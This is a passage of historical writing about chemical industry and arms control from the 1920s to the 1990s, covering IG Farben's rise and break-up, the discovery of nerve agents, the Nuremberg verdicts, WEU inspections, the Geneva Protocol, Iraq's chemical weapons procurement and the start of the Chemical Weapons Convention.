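In March 1919 the US Army also set up the Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory in Washington. Its chemists worked out most of the process in about five years, and one of them, Alfred Larson, developed a catalyst similar to BASF's, probably with the help of samples from Oppau. From 1924 the laboratory gave its results to any firm that wanted them. By 1927 four companies were using its method, but together they made only about 17 tons of ammonia a day. They sold it mainly for refrigeration or used it to make other chemicals, because such small plants could not produce fertilizer cheaply enough.

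All the American plants together fixed roughly 18,000 tons of nitrogen in 1927, less than a tenth of the rate that Oppau and Leuna had reached nine years earlier. But the United States did not need synthetic ammonia as urgently as Germany had. American coke ovens could make more than 600,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year, containing over 120,000 tons of nitrogen, and the country still imported nitrate from Chile. American synthetic ammonia could compete in the fertilizer market only after 1928, when Allied Chemical opened a large works at Hopewell, Virginia.

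### The end of the German monopoly

Germany's share of world dye production fell from more than 80 per cent in 1913 to about half by the mid-1920s. Its share of synthetic ammonia capacity fell even further. In 1919 BASF had the only large synthetic ammonia plants in the world, but by the early 1930s probably more than half of the world's capacity was outside Germany.

Governments had encouraged most of this building for security, as each wanted to be able to supply itself. The result was far too much capacity, and demand then fell when farm prices collapsed in the Depression and farmers bought less fertilizer. By 1931 the world's nitrogen plants could make roughly twice as much as customers wanted. ICI had just greatly expanded Billingham and had to leave much of it idle.

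IG Farben and ICI began dividing markets with Norway's Norsk Hydro in 1929. In August 1930, producers from most of the main European countries formed a nitrogen cartel that set quotas and paid some producers to reduce output. The Chilean nitrate industry made an agreement with the cartel. It broke down in the summer of 1931, prices fell steeply, and the European producers formed a new one in 1932.

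The cartel limited sales but left the plants in place. An idle ammonia works still had military potential, and its owner could restart it much faster than a country without one could build one. For a government worried about its supply of explosives, the spare capacity was a large reserve that fertilizer customers had mostly paid for.

### What spread fastest?

The principle of ammonia synthesis spread first but was the least useful on its own. Haber's patents were public, and BASF demonstrated his method at a congress in New York in 1912. The Allies badly wanted the process but failed to copy it during the war, and the first American plant opened eight years after the one at Oppau. The Allies took only 11 to 14 months to copy mustard gas, which was dangerous to make but, unlike ammonia synthesis, did not require a new branch of engineering.

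Designs and samples helped experienced companies such as Brunner Mond, but these companies still needed years to use them. Buying complete equipment from someone who already knew how to run it was fastest. Noguchi's plant in Japan was working about two and a half years after Casale founded his licensing company. Buyers still had to learn how to use the equipment, however. Casale's American company began production at Niagara Falls in 1924 with machinery from Italy and an Italian representative on hand, but its ammonia contained three to four times as much moisture and foreign gas as refrigeration customers would accept. The company had to install extra distillation equipment.

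The president of that company, Colonel Frederick Pope, had carried knowledge from one industry to another. Before the war, he studied the nitrogen compounds used to make both dyes and explosives. In 1918 he brought a British method for making mustard gas to the United States, and in 1919 he inspected German chemical factories twice. His later firm, the Nitrogen Engineering Corporation, designed a large ammonia works for the Soviet Union at Berezniki in the Urals. Tariffs and patent rules could not have stopped someone like Pope from taking his knowledge to a new customer.

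### Were more producers safer?

The spread of dye-making had the effect on poison gas that Lefebure had hoped for. By the 1930s the major powers all had organic chemical industries, so none could expect a year's lead in a new gas merely because its rivals lacked one. A government considering a gas attack on another industrial country had to expect retaliation in kind, probably quickly.

In 1914 a navy that controlled the route from Chile could cut off the nitrate that large importers needed for both explosives and fertilizer. A country with its own ammonia plants no longer had that weakness. Its people were safer from hunger in a blockade, but domestic plants also made it easier for Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union to prepare for a long war. Other governments lost a way to put pressure on them, and no international inspections replaced it.

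Lefebure's balance also did not protect countries without a chemical industry. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937, and neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

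## IG Farben: a national champion, rearmament and break-up

In the early 1920s, Germany's former enemies were building dye and ammonia works, and the German firms had factories for a much larger trade than they could win back. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst still made many of the same dyes, each with its own plants and sales offices. Carl Duisberg of Bayer had proposed a merger in 1904, after touring the big American trusts, but Hoechst refused. The firms instead formed alliances in which they shared profits but kept their duplicate plants running.

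By the mid-1920s Duisberg preferred a looser arrangement, but Carl Bosch of BASF pressed for a full merger. On 2 December 1925 six companies became IG Farbenindustrie AG, or IG Farben. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst each held 27.4 per cent of the capital, and Agfa and two smaller firms held the rest. Bosch ran the new company and Duisberg chaired its supervisory board. It had about 100,000 employees in 1926 and began closing surplus dye works.

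### The bet on synthetic fuel

Bosch also wanted a company large enough to pay for his next project, making petrol from coal. The chemist Friedrich Bergius had shown before the war that coal would react with hydrogen under high pressure to form oil. BASF, which knew more than anyone about high-pressure reactors, acquired rights to his process. In 1927 IG Farben began producing petrol from brown coal at Leuna, next to the ammonia works.

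The plan assumed oil would become scarce and expensive, but drillers found large new fields in the United States and the Depression cut demand. By the early 1930s, making a litre of petrol cost IG Farben several times as much as importing one before duty. The glut of nitrogen had also reduced the fertilizer profits that were supposed to support the project. In 1929 Standard Oil of New Jersey had bought the rights to the process outside Germany for shares worth about $35 million, but the deal did not make Leuna profitable.

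Some directors wanted to give up on synthetic fuel. Bosch refused, and from then on the firm needed a government that would keep imported fuel expensive or guarantee a price for its own. Heinrich Brüning's government raised the duty on imported fuel in 1931. In 1932 two IG Farben employees visited Adolf Hitler to learn his view of synthetic fuel and found that he strongly supported it.

No member of IG Farben's managing board belonged to the Nazi Party before 1933, and Nazi newspapers had attacked the firm as an "international capitalist Jewish company". In February 1933, after Hitler had become chancellor, the firm gave 400,000 marks to his election campaign, the largest single contribution.

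IG Farben and the state signed a fuel agreement on 14 December 1933. The firm promised to expand Leuna to 350,000 tons a year by the end of 1935, more than three times its original planned capacity. In return, the state guaranteed a price that covered the firm's costs and a 5 per cent return on its capital for ten years. Any profit above that went to the state. The agreement rescued the project, but it made the firm's largest investment depend on a government that wanted to be independent of imports in case of war.

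### Krauch and the Four-Year Plan

In 1936 Hitler ordered the economy to be ready for war within four years and put Hermann Göring in charge. Göring's new raw materials office recruited Carl Krauch, an IG Farben director who had spent his career in high-pressure chemistry, to run its research and development. In 1938 Krauch showed that the official forecasts for explosives and other chemicals were badly wrong. He drew up a replacement plan for fuel, rubber, explosives and poison gas, and Göring made him plenipotentiary for chemical production. Krauch staffed his office largely with people from IG Farben and kept his seat on its board.

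Haber had been only a go-between in the First World War. Krauch, as an official, could decide what the state needed from the chemical industry, and he was also a director of the company most likely to supply it.

Synthetic rubber followed the same course as fuel. The firm's product, Buna, cost much more than natural rubber, and managers hesitated to build a large plant without guaranteed sales. The government wanted army tyres that did not depend on tropical plantations. It lent much of the money and put a duty on imported rubber. IG Farben started work on a plant at Schkopau, near Leuna, in 1936.

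By the end of the Second World War, IG Farben and its subsidiaries made all of Germany's synthetic rubber, about a third of its synthetic fuel, 75 per cent of its nitrogen and 84 per cent of its explosives. In August 1914, by contrast, the dye firms had refused to make explosives.

### Were the managers partners or followers?

In *Industry and Ideology*, the most influential study of IG Farben under the Nazis, the historian Peter Hayes (2000, first published in 1987) argues that the firm could not influence national policy outside its own technical field. The drive for self-sufficiency, the advance towards war and the persecution of the Jews all went ahead even though the firm had favoured other policies. In his account, the managers mostly adapted. Once they had a fuel plant to protect, each further contract was easier to accept than to refuse, and a refusal might have led the state to set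 up a competitor.

In *Opportunistisch en daardoor onmenselijk* ("Opportunistic and therefore inhuman"), a Dutch review of the book, Meyers stresses how respectable these men were. They were well-educated and disliked much of what the Nazis did, yet they produced fuel, rubber and explosives for Hitler's war. Hayes's later work portrays such people less favorably. According to *Profits and Persecution*, the Jewish Book Council's review of his book on Germany's hundred largest companies, most of the managers worked and socialized with Jews while holding antisemitic views. By 1938 IG Farben had removed its Jewish directors and employees.

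Joseph Borkin, who had investigated the firm for the US Justice Department, was much harsher in *The Crime and Punishment of I.G. Farben* (1978). He treated the company as a willing partner of the regime and quoted an American report's conclusion that Germany could not have started its war in September 1939 without IG Farben's plants, research and economic power.

Borkin and Hayes disagree about motives, but their main claims are compatible, since a company can be indispensable to a war without having any say in whether it takes place. Hayes's account is more worrying for anyone who hopes that sensible managers will keep a dual-use industry out of weapons work, because it does not require the managers to have wanted the war.

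### From insecticides to nerve agents

In the mid-1930s Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben's Leverkusen laboratory, was looking for new insecticides. Germany wanted to reduce food imports by losing less of its own crop to pests. On 23 December 1936, the date given by the Collaborative for Health and Environment, he made a compound that killed insects very well. A few weeks later he and an assistant were exposed to a trace of it and were ill for some time. The compound was far too dangerous to people for use on farms.

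The army later called the compound tabun. It was the first nerve agent, a type of poison that interferes with the nerves' control of muscles and can stop a person breathing. The University of Bristol's *A Brief History of Nerve Agents* notes that regulations required the firm to report the discovery to the military. Officers watched a demonstration on animals in Berlin, then had Schrader continue in secret at Elberfeld. In 1938 he discovered sarin, which was even more poisonous. Its name combines letters from the names of people involved, including Schrader and the IG Farben manager Otto Ambros. OUPblog correctly credits the third wartime agent, soman, to the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn, who isolated it in 1944, though some accounts credit Schrader.

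Lefebure had worried that inspectors would not recognize weapons research. In 1936 Schrader himself was not looking for a weapon, so no rule against weapons research would have stopped his work before the discovery. The discovery became a weapon because of the reporting rule and the army's decision to pay for more.

Production was much easier to recognize. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, IG Farben decided in September 1939 to build a nerve agent plant at Dyhernfurth in Silesia, now in Poland. The army paid for it, Ambros led the project, and an IG Farben subsidiary ran the plant. Tabun production began only in 1942, about two and a half years later. BASF had taken just seven months at Oppau, but Dyhernfurth took longer because the engineers had to build a special plant for a substance that could kill them if it leaked. Several workers did die. Prisoners from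 the Gross-Rosen concentration camp worked at the site.

The plant made more than 10,000 tonnes of tabun before Soviet troops reached it early in 1945. Large-scale production of sarin never began, and Germany used neither agent on the battlefield.

Nerve agents therefore weakened one part of Lefebure's argument, his expectation that ordinary dye works would switch to gas within weeks. In *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) judged that weapon production differed more from civilian production than it had before the Second World War, which made inspection easier. SIPRI thought that a nerve agent plant might be converted to make insecticides, but at considerable cost and risk, and that inspectors might have to keep returning to check that nobody had converted it back.

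After the war Schrader worked for Bayer on plant protection. He turned down a British offer to develop chemical weapons and wrote that he had never wanted to do his wartime work on poisons. He had obvious reasons to say so after the war, but his research had begun with insecticides.

### Monowitz and Zyklon B

In early 1941 IG Farben chose a site near the Auschwitz concentration camp, in occupied Poland, for another rubber and fuel plant. The area had coal, water and railway lines, and lay beyond the range of most Allied bombers. In February Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered his officials to support the project, including by supplying prisoners as labour. The firm paid the SS a few marks a day for each prisoner, and the prisoners themselves received nothing.

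At first, guards marched the prisoners several kilometres from the main camp to the building site and back. In October 1942 the SS opened a separate camp at Monowitz, beside the site. When prisoners became too weak to work, the SS sent them to the gas chambers at Birkenau. Estimates of the number who died range from about 10,000 to more than 25,000. The plant produced some methanol but no rubber.

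Monowitz was the worst case of IG Farben's much wider use of forced labour. In 1943 almost half of the company's 330,000 workers were slave labourers or conscripts, including about 30,000 prisoners from Auschwitz.

The firm also owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, a company that sold the pesticide Zyklon B. Chemists connected with Haber's institute had helped develop the pesticide after the First World War, and customers used it to fumigate ships, warehouses and clothing. The SS used it to murder about a million people, most of them Jews, in the gas chambers at Auschwitz and other camps. Zyklon B was a civilian product and needed no conversion. The camps also bought it to kill lice, and the murders used only a small part of what Degesch sold, so sales figures alone would not have revealed the killing.

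### The Nuremberg verdicts

An American military court at Nuremberg tried 23 IG Farben managers between August 1947 and July 1948. The prosecutors brought five charges.

| Charge | Managers convicted |
|---|---|
| Planning and waging aggressive war | None |
| Plundering property in occupied countries | 9 |
| Slave labour and mass murder | 5 |
| Membership of the SS (three defendants) | None |
| Conspiracy | None |

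The court convicted Fritz ter Meer, who had been responsible for the rubber programme, on two charges, so the total number of men convicted was thirteen. Krauch received six years, ter Meer seven, and Ambros and the chief engineer at Monowitz eight each.

The problem of dual use was central to the acquittals on aggressive war. The judges accepted that the firm had rearmed Germany on a huge scale, but rearmament was not itself a crime. The prosecutors had to show that the managers knew Hitler was planning to attack other countries, and a fuel or rubber plant could equally have served a country that feared attack. The court saw the managers as followers, not makers, of policy, which is close to what Hayes later argued. It also acquitted those linked to Degesch, because the prosecutors had not proved that they knew what the SS was doing with Zyklon B.

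Most of the judges limited convictions for forced labour to men with close ties to the Auschwitz project or to the allocation of workers. Judge Paul Hebert dissented because he thought the whole managing board shared responsibility, having approved the project and known about the labour. His reasoning would have placed a much heavier duty on directors of large companies, who can otherwise argue that another department handled the matter.

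The American authorities had released all the convicted men by early 1951. Ter Meer became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board a few years later. In 1951 Norbert Wollheim, a survivor of Monowitz, sued what remained of IG Farben for his unpaid labour. He won in 1953, and in 1957 the company agreed to pay 30 million marks to settle the claims of other former prisoners.

### Output limits and the break-up

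In November 1945 the four occupying powers adopted a law that seized all of IG Farben's property in Germany. It called for them to destroy plants built only for war, use others for reparations and split up the ownership of the rest. This went far beyond Versailles, which had left the companies intact.

The powers also limited civilian output, roughly as Lefebure had proposed for nitrogen. Their plan of March 1946 allowed Germany 40 per cent of its 1936 capacity in basic chemicals such as chlorine and sulphuric acid, and 80 per cent of its 1936 output of medicines. It allowed 36,000 tons of dyes a year, about a quarter of what German works had made in 1913. The plan was also meant to end production of synthetic fuel, rubber and ammonia, but Germany could keep those plants until it could pay for imports.

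That exception mattered because Germans were hungry, and closing the ammonia works would have reduced the next harvest. The Western powers also wanted the country to pay its own way, and as relations with the Soviet Union worsened they wanted it as an ally. They raised the limits in 1947 and had lifted nearly all of them by 1951. The plan tried to reduce latent war potential by shrinking the whole industry. It lasted only a few years because the occupiers had to bear the cost of a poor and badly fed Germany.

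The occupation zones had already divided the company. Hoechst was in the American zone, Bayer in the British and BASF in the French. Leuna and Schkopau were in the Soviet zone, where the authorities removed equipment and later turned the works into state enterprises. American officials at first wanted to divide the western plants into dozens of independent companies. German managers and many British officials replied that small firms could not pay for research or compete abroad, and they largely prevailed. By the early 1950s BASF, Bayer and Hoechst were independent companies again, alongside a few smaller ones. IG Farben survived until 2012 as a shell company that settled debts and claims.

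### West Germany gives up chemical weapons

In 1954 West Germany's neighbours wanted its soldiers in NATO but still feared its industry. On 3 October Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that his country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The declaration became part of a treaty between West Germany, Italy, France, Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which formed the Western European Union (WEU).

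The UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955) defined a chemical weapon as equipment designed to use the toxic or similar properties of a substance for military purposes. Substances suitable for such equipment also counted, except in quantities that did "not exceed peaceful civilian requirements". Phosgene for a dye works was therefore legal, but it counted as a weapon if there was more of it than civilian customers could need. The Treaty of Versailles had no such rule for chemicals with both civilian and military uses.

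The treaty set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check that the promise was kept. Each of the agency's seemingly broad powers had a limit.

| What the agency could do | Limit |
|---|---|
| Visit factories, depots and military units | Only on the European mainland, and not units or depots under NATO authority |
| Look for finished weapons and listed components | Not production processes, or materials meant for civilian use |
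| Enter on demand and see accounts and documents | Detailed rules had to protect the rights of private owners |
| Carry out checks at irregular intervals | No routine inspections |
| Report a violation to the WEU's council | The council decided by majority vote what to do |

The most serious limit for chemicals was that the agency could not examine processes. To detect a gas like Lefebure's four-step example, it would have had to catch the last step or find the finished product. Governments accepted this limit partly to protect trade secrets.

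According to an October 1954 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, arms factories would face "snap checks", but these proved difficult to arrange at private firms. In 1957 the seven members of the Western European Union signed a convention to give surprise inspections a proper legal basis. It could take effect only when all seven had ratified it, as a British minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control*. Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning measures to be taken by member States*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists six ratifications and none by France. France had most wanted controls on Germany, but by not ratifying the convention it held up the power to make them effective.

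In practice the agency had about 20 experts for all types of weapon. They compared each government's annual declarations with NATO data, then sent teams of three to visit sites after warning the government, according to *Armaments control*, a history by CVCE, a European research centre. In 1962 they made 22 inspections in West Germany, six of them at missile depots or units (Hansard, 1963). The agency never inspected American forces, which kept chemical weapons at Hanau, near Frankfurt.

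By 1971 the agency had reported no violations, and no evidence has emerged since that West Germany secretly made chemical weapons. This is weak evidence of whether inspectors would have caught a violation. SIPRI argued that verification can deter cheating without being close to perfect. If three independent methods each have a one-in-five chance of finding a violation, the violator escapes with probability 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The agency had two main methods, documents and visits. If each had the same one-in-five chance every year, a violator would escape both for five years with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. But that calculation assumes the checks are independent, and a plant missing from one year's declaration would probably be missing from the next.

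The promise had the same gap as the Versailles ban on making gas "in Germany". Kelle, in *Preventing Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, points out that Adenauer renounced only production on German territory. The government said in 1972 that it would not develop, acquire or keep chemical weapons either, but German law still allowed officials to license many activities connected with them. Parliament did not ban these activities until 1990, after export scandals. France and West Germany had already relied on the same wording in 1957, when they secretly agreed to cooperate on nuclear weapons research, since Adenauer's promise did not forbid Germans to work on such weapons in a neighbouring country.

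The agency was more useful politically. CVCE credits it with restoring trust between France and Germany, and most of its later disputes were between France and Britain.

### Did concentration make the industry easier to control?

The merger made the chemical industry easier for the Nazis to control. The government secured much of the country's future fuel with one contract, and one director on Göring's staff gave it access to the whole group's research, plants and engineers. But the government could also force separate companies to cooperate. In 1934 it compelled ten brown-coal producers, including IG Farben, to found and finance another synthetic fuel company. The dye firms had also switched to war work in 1914 and 1915, long before they merged.

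The merger's more important effect was probably financial. BASF alone would have struggled to absorb the losses on synthetic fuel until 1933. If it had given up on the fuel, its managers would have had less need of a government that wanted the fuel for war.

Concentration also helped the Allies, who could seize the company under a single law, read its central files and try its board. But they could do this only because they had conquered and occupied all of Germany, which they had not done in 1919, and with that much power they could have seized three companies almost as easily.

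The break-up did much less to control the industry. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst kept their main works and laboratories, and by the 1970s each was larger than IG Farben had been. West Germany then had at least as much latent war potential in chemistry as before the war. Kelle attributes the country's restraint to a political culture that had turned against militarism and to its place in Western alliances, neither of which depended on the size of its chemical companies. A single large company was useful to whoever controlled the state, which meant the Nazis for twelve years and then the Allies.

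## The 1925 Geneva Protocol: a ban on use without limits on production

In June 1925, six months before the German dye firms merged into IG Farben, governments tried a different way of controlling chemical weapons. In the Geneva Protocol, states promised not to use gas in war, without limiting how much they could make. This was an end-use ban, a rule that forbids a harmful use but leaves the underlying technology lawful.

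### What the parties promised

The agreement fills about a page. Its text in the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* opens by saying that civilized opinion has justly condemned "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids, materials and devices. In the operative sentence, the parties accept the prohibition on such use, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare" and agree to be bound "as between themselves". They also promise to try to persuade other states to join. The Protocol took effect on 8 February 1928 and had 147 parties by June 2025.

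The Protocol did not limit research, production or stockpiles. It set up no inspectorate, named no body to investigate accusations and set no penalties. NTI, an American arms control organization, says it also implicitly excludes civil wars.

Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the words "as between themselves" made the ban a contract. A party had no obligation under it to colonies, rebel groups or states that had not joined. If one party used gas, its victim could use gas in return. Many governments stated this in reservations when they ratified. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, for example, declared that the Protocol would no longer bind them towards any enemy that violated it or whose allies did.

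These reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. A government that kept the right to retaliate with gas had a lawful reason to make and store it. According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme was highest on the eve of the Second World War. Most governments withdrew their reservations much later, including France in 1996 and Russia in 2001.

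### From The Hague to Washington

The Hague conference of 1899 had dealt with poison and gas shells in two separate rules. Zanders traces the split to a change in language during the nineteenth century, when "poison" came to mean natural toxins and people used words such as "asphyxiating" for the new products of industry. The United States refused to sign the declaration on gas shells. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, argued that a future weapon might be decisive without causing needless suffering.

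After the war Britain raised the subject of gas at the League of Nations. In October 1920 the League's military advisers replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers. They also thought that limits on peacetime production would not prevent its use in war. The French delegate René Viviani argued that stopping the use of gas would require stopping its manufacture, which would be even harder than stopping the manufacture of guns.

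The United States, which had stayed out of the League, invited the main naval powers to a conference in Washington in November 1921. The conference's subcommittee on gas had found production impossible to restrict, and it wanted to ban only gas attacks on cities, leaving armies free to use gas against each other. The members argued that no country could risk binding itself to a ban that an unscrupulous enemy might break. They also feared confusion, because high explosives give off poisonous gases too, and soldiers might mistake the victims for casualties of a gas attack.

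The American delegation's advisory committee disagreed with these experts and called for a complete ban on use. Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, drafted the ban, which became Article V of a treaty signed in February 1922. France refused to ratify the treaty because it also restricted submarines, so it never took effect.

### Why the delegates dropped the export ban

The conference that produced the Protocol met in Geneva on 4 May 1925 to regulate the international arms trade. Three days later Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". Burton himself pointed out that somebody would have to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and that countries that made gas would have an advantage over those that had to import it.

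The conference's military committee could not solve the first problem. Its Italian rapporteur, General de Marinis, quoted the French scientist André Mayer, who had told the League that most war chemicals were common materials and that making them differed little from making medicines. The delegates had dealt with sporting guns by listing weapons, but they soon saw that lists would not work for chemicals, because the same compound would belong on both the civilian and the military list and chemists kept discovering new compounds. The French colonel Édouard Réquin thought that a treaty might at most stop the sale of certain shells filled with gas.

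Because Burton's wording referred to purpose, it would not in principle have restricted the dye trade. In practice, an exporter could have said that a cylinder of phosgene was for a dye works, and a customs officer could not have checked this from its contents.

The second problem was political. The Turkish delegate explained that a country with a chemical industry would always have the advantage in a gas war, and that its neighbours would have to import gas to keep up. An export ban would have left Britain, Germany and the United States able to make gas while denying it to Turkey or Greece. Arms Control Law notes that several European governments thought helping weaker states acquire gas was good for their own security. This was close to Lefebure's view that a monopoly was more dangerous than having more producers.

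Dual use made the export ban very hard to enforce, but the ban's unequal treatment of producing and importing countries may have done as much to defeat it. The importing countries would have objected even if inspectors had a perfect test for war gases. De Marinis said he would not vote for any trade ban, but that Italy would support a ban on use, which would at least apply equally to producers and importers.

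The military committee proposed leaving this to a later conference. On 5 June the Swiss delegate objected to the delay, and Burton suggested reusing the article from the Washington treaty. The main powers had already signed that wording, so the delegates agreed on a text in only five days. They extended the ban to bacteriological warfare at the insistence of the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski.

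The protocol also kept Root's statement that treaties binding most of the world's powers already prohibited gas, although the conference's legal committee had been unable to agree that international law prohibited it. The Washington treaty was not in force, and the Versailles ban applied to Germany.

### Why the United States took fifty years

American diplomats had proposed the Protocol and supplied its wording, but the Senate did not approve it until 1974. The Senate had approved the 1922 treaty by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after it was signed. President Calvin Coolidge sent the Protocol to the Senate in January 1926, but debate did not begin until that December, almost eighteen months after the signing.

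The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, whose future depended on gas, used the time to organize opposition. Veterans' groups, chemical manufacturers and the American Chemical Society joined it. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the wartime gas service. The opponents argued that gas was more humane than explosives, that nations at war would use any effective weapon regardless of what they had signed, and that the treaty would stop the country from preparing for gas warfare. The last claim was legally wrong, since the Protocol allowed every kind of preparation, but politically plausible, because Congress might well refuse to pay for a weapon that the country had promised not to use first.

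The opponents' lobbying was effective, but it met very little resistance. The administration had not enlisted the Army and Navy in support, and William Borah, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was the only senator who spoke for ratification. When he saw that he lacked the necessary two-thirds majority, he had the Protocol sent back to his committee without a vote.

President Harry Truman withdrew the Protocol from the Senate in 1947 along with other neglected treaties. In the 1960s American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and other governments accused them of breaking the ban. The US government replied that the Protocol did not cover such chemicals. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly rejected that view by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions.

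President Richard Nixon had announced a month earlier that he would resubmit the Protocol. A letter from Alan Nixon (1973), then president of the American Chemical Society, shows that the society had reversed its long opposition to the Protocol by September 1970. But the administration wanted to exempt tear gas and herbicides, and the Senate committee would not accept this. The deadlock ended in December 1974, when President Gerald Ford's administration renounced the first use of both in war as a matter of policy, with exceptions such as rescuing aircrews and controlling rioting prisoners. The Senate then approved the Protocol unanimously, and Ford ratified it in January 1975.

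### Who used gas and who did not

If the legal promise had been decisive, parties to the Protocol should have behaved better than states outside it. The dates in the table are from the U.S. Department of State.

| Country and war | Party since | Could its enemies reply with gas? | Used lethal gas in battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | 1928 | No | Yes |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | 1970 | No | Yes |
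| Germany in Europe, 1939–45 | 1929 | Yes | Not as a regular weapon |
| Britain in Europe, 1939–45 | 1930 | Yes | No |
| United States, 1941–45 | 1975 | Yes | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | 1931 | Barely | Yes |

The ability to retaliate fits this record much better than membership in the Protocol does. But six cases are weak evidence, and the countries that could retaliate also had gas masks and trained troops, so an attacker had less to gain.

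Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia plainly violated the Protocol. Ethiopia joined the Protocol on 7 October 1935, four days after the Italian invasion began, and Italian aircraft were dropping mustard gas by the end of the year. Italy called this a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities against prisoners, but Ethiopia had not used gas. The League had already imposed economic sanctions because of the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

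Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so it was not legally bound. It had accepted the 1899 ban on gas shells but still used irritants and later mustard gas against Chinese troops. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to retaliate on China's behalf. Japanese forces appear to have used less gas in the last years of the war, though by then they also had reason to fear American attacks on Japan itself.

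### Why the armies in Europe held back

Historians usually give four reasons why Germany and its enemies did not use gas on the main European battlefields of the Second World War: law, fear of retaliation, the military's dislike of gas, and lack of preparation. The importance of each reason changed during the war.

At the start of the war, dislike of gas and poor preparation probably did the most to prevent its use. German commanders wanted fast advances, and their own troops would have had to cross any ground they contaminated. The army also relied on horses, which were hard to protect. Britain had little gas ready in 1939 and 1940, and Germany was not yet making tabun.

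By 1943 both sides had large stocks, and fear of retaliation better explains why neither used gas against the other. British and American bombers could have dropped gas on German cities, where not everyone had a mask. Germany had a nerve agent that its enemies lacked, but according to post-war testimony, the IG Farben manager Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies probably had it too. If he did, his mistaken estimate helped to deter Germany.

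The law was a weaker restraint. In the summer of 1940 British leaders prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in England, which would have been first use against another party to the Protocol. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against them mainly for practical reasons, including the danger of retaliation.

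But the law probably had some effect on what leaders thought they could defend in public. In June 1943 Roosevelt said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and promised that the United States would not use it first. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, but he borrowed its language and made the same promise. The ban also gave officers who disliked gas a reason not to plan to use it, and armies that had neglected gas were less tempted to start using it.

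This restraint applied only to combat. During the same years, the Nazis murdered millions of Jews and other civilians with gas. *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* notes that Allied leaders did not regard those killings as chemical warfare.

### How Iraq bought a gas industry

Iraq and Iran had both been parties to the Protocol for about half a century when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Iraq began using mustard gas on a significant scale in 1983. In March 1984 UN specialists confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used in the fighting. This was the first known use of a nerve agent in battle. The Security Council condemned chemical warfare several times but imposed no penalties on Iraq. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. Most of the dead were Iraq's own citizens, and the Protocol gave them little if any protection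 because it was a promise between states.

Iraq lacked the chemical industry that Germany had in 1914, so it bought equipment from abroad. Its main chemical weapons complex, near Samarra, belonged to the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The West German laboratory supplier Karl Kolb and a related company, Pilot Plant, provided production equipment in the early 1980s. Kolb maintained that the equipment was for pesticides. By some accounts, Iraqi buyers had earlier approached the British company ICI, which refused because it suspected a military purpose.

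Iraq bought precursors through ordinary chemical traders. In 1983 the Dutch company KBS bought about 500 tons of thiodiglycol for Iraq from a Belgian plant owned by the American firm Phillips Petroleum. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and textile dyeing, but a single reaction turns it into mustard gas, and this order was enough to make several hundred tons of the gas. Phillips turned down a further order the next year. Firms in Singapore, India and Egypt also supplied Iraq.

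Many of the early sales seem to have been lawful. The Protocol did not restrict trade, and in 1983 most supplier countries required no special licence for these chemicals. The legal dispute over the German equipment was whether its makers had specially designed it for weapons, which is hard to prove when a plant could also make pesticides. Governments began to require licences for some precursors in 1984, and selling those precursors without a licence could then be a crime. In 1986 a Dutch court fined another trading company, Melchemie, for breaking the new rules.

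The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat went on selling Iraq thiodiglycol, more than 1,000 tons of it, until 1988. In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to fifteen years in prison for complicity in war crimes, and an appeal court later increased the sentence to seventeen. The judges found that he knew what Iraq was making, whereas nobody had proved such knowledge in the Zyklon B case at Nuremberg. His conviction also depended on Iraq having used the gas, because the same sales would not have made him an accomplice to a war crime if Iraq had only stored it.

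## The Chemical Weapons Convention: banning purposes and listing chemicals

While Iraq was buying its gas industry, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons altogether, and not only their use. Progress was slow. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, one obstacle was how to separate chemicals relevant to weapons from those in legitimate industrial use, which the delegates of 1925 had also failed to solve. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the negotiators finished in 1992, whether a chemical is a weapon depends on what its owner intends to do with it, while lists of chemicals determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors visit.

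### A ban defined by purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers the treaty and publishes its official text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. In Article I, governments promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also promise not to prepare to use them or help anyone else to do so, and they must destroy the weapons and weapons plants they already have. The treaty closes the main gaps in the Geneva Protocol by barring parties from retaliating with gas, using it in a civil war, or attaching reservations to the treaty's articles.

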